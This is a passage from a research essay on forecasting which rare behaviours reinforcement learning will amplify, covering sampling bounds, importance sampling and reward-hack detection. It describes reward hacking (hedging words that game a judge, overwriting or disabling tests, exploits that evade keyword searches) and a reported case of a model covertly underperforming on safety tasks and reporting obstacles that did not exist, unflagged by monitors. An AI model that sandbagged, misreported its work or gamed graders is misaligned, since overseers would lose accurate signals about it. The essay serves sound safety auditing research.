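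Training reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. It also made abstention more consistent across levels of reasoning effort. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41 percent of the test questions it declined at low effort, compared with 12 percent afterward. An audit at low effort would therefore have overestimated how often the starting checkpoint declined at high effort, so auditors have to match reasoning effort as well as the template and temperature.

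An earlier version of the reward shows how a forecast about hedging could go wrong. It had five levels, from highest to lowest:

1. a confident correct answer;
2. a hedged correct answer;
3. an abstention;
4. a hedged wrong answer;
5. a confident wrong answer.

The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Words such as "probably" could change the reward without changing the answer's reliability. An auditor who counted hedging phrases might have correctly forecast their increase but mistaken it for better calibration.

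Reflection switched from five reward levels to three and told the judge to penalize empty answers and lists of several answers. The judge now treats a hedged answer as an abstention, so it earns 0.5 whether right or wrong. The five-level scheme gave hedged answers and plain abstentions different rewards, so the same starting counts would lead to different forecasts under the two schemes. An auditor would benefit from labeling the two behaviors separately, then scoring both with the planned judge.

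### Deception

Deception is harder to forecast because it is harder to label. A false statement might be a lie or an honest mistake, and the text of one response is often not enough to tell which. Reflection's forecasts name markdown and stock templates, which can be recognized from the text, so its results don't establish that the method would work for deception.

The reward may also be of little help. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* points out that reward functions generally don't depend on a model's internal processing or written reasoning. Two rollouts with the same final answer then earn the same reward, even if the model reasons honestly in one and reasons about how to mislead the grader in the other. Which kind of reasoning the model ends up using may depend heavily on how common each was at the start of training.

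Suppose that 60 percent of rollouts solve a task by working on the task itself, 6 percent solve it by working out what the grader will reward, and 34 percent fail. Training then reduces failures to 1 percent. The replicator equation preserves the 10 to 1 ratio between the two kinds of reasoning, so grader-focused reasoning ends at 9 percent. The softmax law favors the more common kind, so grader-focused reasoning ends at 1.5 percent. If the starting shares were swapped, task-focused reasoning would fall to 1.5 percent under the softmax law.

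Deceptive reasoning is the most favorable case for the hypothesis that training amplifies whatever is common, because reward can't distinguish it from the alternatives. An accurate count of it in base-model samples would therefore be unusually valuable, but that count depends on the model writing down its reasoning honestly and completely.

A recent case suggests that deception may not be obvious in a model's written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an OpenAI report about its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that on safety tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

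OpenAI confirmed the pattern by giving Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities work. It is unclear whether this was deception. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly.

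The behavior had not appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, so measurements on that model would have given no warning. But an auditor could apply the same paired design to a starting checkpoint, because the design compares results and doesn't need a judge to recognize deception in any single rollout. For an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 10 percent from 16 percent, the auditor would need about 490 independent grading items under each description. Items from the same task aren't independent, so a real audit would need more.

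## What can be said about behaviors too rare to appear in the sample?

An audit that finds no cases of a behavior still limits how common the behavior can be. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no cases in n independent rollouts, to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behavior never appears in 10,000 rollouts, the upper bound on its frequency is about 0.03 percent. That is a weak guarantee for a large training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a four-week run of 100 million rollouts, and a behavior at 0.03 percent would appear in 30,000 of them.

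| Rollouts in an audit with no cases | Upper bound on the base rate | Cases this allows in 100 million rollouts | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 | 63% |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 | Nearly 100% |

A one-in-a-million behavior has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in an audit of 10,000 rollouts, even though a run of Beam's size would contain about 100 cases if every prompt allowed it. Sampling can't realistically rule such a behavior out. For 95 percent confidence that a run will contain no more than one case on average, an auditor would have to sample three times as many rollouts as the run contains without finding the behavior.

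The bound also assumes that the rollouts are independent. Suppose a model shows a behavior in half of its rollouts on one prompt in 200 and never on the others, so the overall rate is 0.25 percent. An audit with 100 rollouts on each of 100 prompts has a 61 percent chance of including none of the affected prompts. The auditor would then report a bound of 0.03 percent, though the true rate is about eight times higher. One rollout on each of 10,000 prompts would show about 25 cases, so an audit for rare behaviors needs many prompts. If the judge overlooks some cases, the correct bound is higher still.

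### From a few cases to a common behavior

Even if a behavior occurs a hundred times in a run, training will amplify it only if it also has a reward advantage. A hack has no such advantage on a problem that the model always solves honestly.

Forecasting how long a rewarded behavior would take to spread is also very hard at such low rates. Going from one in a million to half of all rollouts takes three times as long as going from 1 percent to half under the replicator equation, but about 9,200 times as long under the softmax law. Meanwhile, updates on other behaviors can make the rare one less frequent, as happened to the rare switch of tools in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle game.

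The auditor can still measure the reward for a behavior that never appears in the sample by writing a few examples of it and running the planned grader on them. If the grader gives full reward to a program that disables the tests, the developer has good reason to fix the grader, even if the audit found no such programs.

### Behaviors that depend on the situation

A behavior can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose a coding model overwrites the tests in 30 percent of rollouts where it can edit the test file, but only one training prompt in 50,000 allows this. An audit that samples one rollout on each of 10,000 randomly chosen training prompts has an 82 percent chance of including no such prompt and a 94 percent chance of never showing the behavior. Twenty rollouts on a single prompt with an editable test file would almost certainly show it.

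Training could quickly amplify a behavior with an overall rate of six in a million if the behavior is common on the prompts that allow it. If it were instead spread evenly over all prompts, it would appear in only about one in 21,000 groups of eight.

An auditor can find out what a behavior depends on by changing one feature of the situation at a time. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features affected unsanctioned behavior in 23 language models and 11 test environments. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they would matter to a model pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two sets contributed about equally to explaining the models' behavior. An auditor who varied only the incentives in a prompt could therefore miss much of what triggers a behavior.

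### Extrapolating from the most susceptible prompts

Prompts differ greatly in how likely they are to bring out a behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most susceptible prompts in a small test set to forecast the most susceptible one in a much larger set. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a response to it shows the behavior, and convert this to a score:

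$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, log S should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The algorithm uses that line:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test set and convert it to a score.
2. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
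3. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives the forecast for the highest score among n prompts.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts is 1 percent and the tenth-highest is 0.1 percent. On a line through those two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two-thirds. The forecast for the highest probability is then 4.6 percent among 10,000 prompts and 12.9 percent among 100,000.

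A prompt like the last one matters for training because, at a rate of 12.9 percent, the behavior would appear in about two-thirds of groups of eight samples on that prompt, even if its average rate over all prompts were tiny.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the value for the most susceptible of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

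In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but the same harmful content could be worded in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 responses per prompt. The forecasts were still fairly accurate. In 75 percent of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

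The sampling version fails when the behavior is absent from every response, because every estimate of p is then zero and there is no line to fit. Even with enough cases to fit one, the forecast depends on which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and did not test the forecast on later prompts of a different kind. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may have more to do with how a dataset's prompts vary than with how the model behaves in a given situation. The forecast is also for a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model at every step.

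### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling on a limited budget. They drew random inputs, such as strings of Python tokens, and estimated how often a small language model would choose a particular token next. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

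One of the methods, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the model's internal activations. Just before its last step, the model represents an input as a list of numbers, from which it calculates a score for every possible next token. QLD recombines parts of these lists:

1. Record the list for each of n random inputs.
2. Split every list into a part along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it.
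3. Combine each first part with each remainder, which gives n² artificial lists.
4. Count the share of artificial lists in which the target token has the highest score.

QLD can give a nonzero estimate for a token that none of the inputs produced, because it combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. But QLD assumes the two parts are independent, and they may be uncorrelated without being independent.

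Wu and Hilton also tried two methods based on importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results to correct for that. Both methods search for inputs that raise the target token's score. They gave smaller errors than QLD, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling.

This ranking relied on an adjustment that an auditor couldn't make. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's results using the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that step. The importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

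Parulekar and Liu propose a method based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into more common stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be the last of six stages, each with a 10 percent probability once the previous one has happened. At every stage, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and randomly varies the copies. It then multiplies the stage probabilities to estimate the probability of the rare event.

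The new method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. QLD did better under scoring rules that heavily penalize underestimates. Such rules may be better suited to a safety audit, since an underestimate could lead a developer to ignore a real problem.

Estimating an event's probability without any examples of it would be valuable when examples are hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search could find an input that produces a given output, but that output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

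For behaviors that depend on the situation, they also suggest defining a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive after release, then estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior over that distribution. This could in principle reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being trained.

These methods are far from working on rollouts. The test models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the event was the output of a single token at temperature zero. A reward hack can take hundreds of tokens, and whether the grader will accept the finished program can't be predicted from the model's activations at one position.

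### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more

Importance sampling can also work on complete responses. The auditor samples from a proposal model q, in which the behavior is common, and weights every response x by its probability under the model of interest, p:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here h is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. If the proposal model q is 1,000 times as likely to write a response as the model of interest p, that response counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every response showing the behavior that p can produce.

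Most individual estimates can still be far too low. Suppose a model cheats in one way with a probability of 9 in a million and in another with a probability of 1 in a million, for a total of 10 in a million. The proposal model cheats the first way in 0.1 percent of its responses and the second way in 50 percent. Of 100 responses from the proposal model, about 50 will show the second kind of cheating, but there is a 90 percent chance that none will show the first. The estimate will then be about 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. If the first kind appears once, its weight raises the estimate to about 91 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but an auditor who runs the procedure once will probably get the low answer.

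In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made proposal models by steering instruction-tuned models. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the activations while the model generated text. To keep the responses plausible under the original model, they could mix in its predictions or switch back to it after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered responses mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, they reported that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

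They used the same approach for sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling in every comparison, and improved on it more when the behavior was rarer.

The study also found that a small sample can badly understate how often a model misbehaves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. Wording also mattered. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one request and 19 percent for a paraphrase of it.

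But the comparison with ordinary counts left out every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. The method's accuracy is unknown for those requests, where an auditor would most want to use it, even though it produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion.

Researchers are developing other ways to reach rare responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) obtains a proposal model by changing the original model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through possible responses instead of a proposal model. Angell and colleagues note that the random-walk experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, not safety failures.

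Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe model but extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blended the next-token scores of Qwen3-4B with those of a copy modified to stop refusing, measured how often several blends complied with harmful requests, and extended the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate changed roughly linearly with the original's share of the blend. For example, if a blend with 70 percent of the original complied 10 percent of the time and one with 80 percent complied 1 percent of the time, the forecast for the original alone would be 0.01 percent.

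Qwen had refused every request in the test 100 times out of 100, and the task was to identify which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts and did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The straight line is also only an empirical pattern, observed in one pair of models.

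### Importance sampling for reward hacks

In 2026, EleutherAI tested whether importance sampling could detect a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still rare. The study used about 1,200 programming problems, again with 26 kinds of exploit and both a flawed and a secure grader. Each problem came with a hint that gave enough information to carry out the exploit. The subject model, GPT-OSS-20B, had already been post-trained. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on one set of exploits, saved checkpoints along the way, and measured how often it used exploits from another set.

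The proposal distribution covered only the opening words of the model's reasoning. EleutherAI obtained these by a procedure it calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the subject model on questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Have the donor write both reasoning and a solution for each test problem. About 34 percent of its solutions were successful exploits.
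3. Take the first words of the reasoning from those exploits.
4. Put them at the start of the subject model's reasoning and let it write the rest.

The estimated rate for a set of problems T is

$$\hat p(E\mid T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t}E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p_n(y_i\mid t)}{q_n(y_i\mid t)}$$

For attempt i on problem t, yᵢ is the n-word opening and xᵢ is the completed response. Eₜ(xᵢ) is 1 if that response is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, and mₜ is the number of attempts. The fraction is the subject model's probability of writing the opening divided by the donor's.

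The donor never trained on reasoning text, so its reasoning should still resemble the subject model's. The measurements support this. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the subject model. Openings that Claude wrote on request averaged −28.8, and those from a donor in the Qwen family averaged −44.5. The related donor's 100-word openings led to exploits 18.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for Claude's and 3.8 percent for the Qwen donor's.

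EleutherAI then compared the estimates with exploit rates from ordinary sampling, which used 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is uncertain because only two exploits turned up in roughly 10,000 attempts at that checkpoint. But even at the bottom of its 95 percent Wilson interval, about 0.005 percent, the true rate would be more than 10,000 times the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while exploits became more common. The last two estimates exceed 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy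 the weights were.

The early estimates were too low because the donor's openings represented an unusual way of hacking. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind naturally occurring exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, the reasoning behind three of the four exploits contained none of these words. The same was true of 62.5 percent of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, and 16.7 percent of 192 at checkpoint 44. In most early cases, ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the grader. Importance sampling targeted deliberate hacks and missed these accidental ones, just as the invented proposal model usually missed the more common kind of cheating.

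A word list can miss exploit reasoning that uses other words, so the true share of accidental hacks may be lower. Still, the finding is a problem for methods that look for early hacks by prompting or searching for suspicious reasoning.

### Did the trend predict which exploits would emerge?

EleutherAI also tried using the change in the estimates, since their absolute level was so unreliable. For each kind of exploit, the group fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope as a score to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10 percent. The rate exceeded that level in 6 of 16 cases, where a case is one kind of exploit in one trained model.

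The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen emerging case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-emerging one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The slopes reached 0.90 at the first cutoff, around the fifth training step, and 1.00 at the second, around the fourteenth. At the second cutoff, openings from the Qwen donor reached 0.82 and those from Claude reached 0.52.

The perfect AUC came from an easy comparison. Eight of the ten non-emerging cases came from control training on ordinary data, and two came from the model trained on exploits. So 48 of the 60 pairs that AUC compares set a model trained on exploits against one that wasn't. A score that only distinguished the two kinds of training, and ranked the other 12 pairs at random, would have an average AUC of 0.90. Ranking those 12 correctly as well is encouraging, but random ranking would do so once in 28 tries.

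The published comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative predictor, the trend in the number of exploits found by ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling had already found 56 by checkpoint 15, so that count might have predicted the outcome just as well.

EleutherAI also used a training method, SFT, that was easier to predict than reinforcement learning. It chose SFT partly because it gave a smoother learning curve. SFT examples directly teach the model to exploit, regardless of how often it did so before training. With reinforcement learning, one run may find an exploit that another run on the same problems misses.

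It is also unclear how new the test exploits were to the model. The write-up describes them as separate from the training exploits, but one line lists the 611-problem test split as the training data, and the reported number of passes through the data is consistent with that size. If that line is right, the prediction task was even easier.

### Prompts that elicit a behavior on purpose

An auditor can train a second model to write prompts that produce a rare behavior, rather than waiting for it to appear. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this for a range of target behaviors. The models' prompts succeeded on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and produced hallucinations 85 percent of the time.

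Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt later developed the propensity bound (PRBO) at the nonprofit lab Transluce. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a stated criterion. EleutherAI explains that a reinforcement learning agent writes the prompts and a KL penalty keeps them natural. The agent's reward compares the probabilities that the target model and a steered proposal model give to responses, so the agent can improve its prompts even before the target model shows the behavior.

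Importance sampling leads to a simple bound of this kind. If a proposal model q always produces the behavior, then

$$\log P(\text{behavior}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. In the example with two ways of cheating, a proposal model that always cheats the second way gives a bound of 1 in a million, although the true rate is 10 in a million. A high lower bound is therefore evidence that the behavior is common on that prompt, but a low one doesn't show that it is rare.

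Even a high bound on one prompt does not mean that the behavior will occur in training. If Nₓ is the number of training rollouts on prompt x, the expected number of cases before the model changes is

$$\sum_x N_x\,P(\text{behavior}\mid x)$$

A prompt that elicits a hack 85 percent of the time adds nothing to this sum if it never appears in training, while a hack that occurs once in a million rollouts on every training prompt adds 100 cases in a run of Beam's size. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that a search can find cases too rare to come up in deployment and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

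Eliciting the behavior with natural prompts helps only partly, because a natural prompt may still be unlike any in the training set. An auditor can use an elicited case to work out what triggers the behavior, then look for that trigger in the training prompts. For example, if the trigger is an editable test file, the auditor can list every training problem that has such a file and sample those problems heavily. If no training prompt contains the trigger, reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce the behavior, though users' prompts might still trigger it after release.

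When a program can detect a behavior, the training run provides a much larger sample than any audit. A run of Beam's size averages about 3.6 million rollouts a day. If a behavior had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on every prompt, it would appear three or four times on the first day, before training had done much to amplify it.
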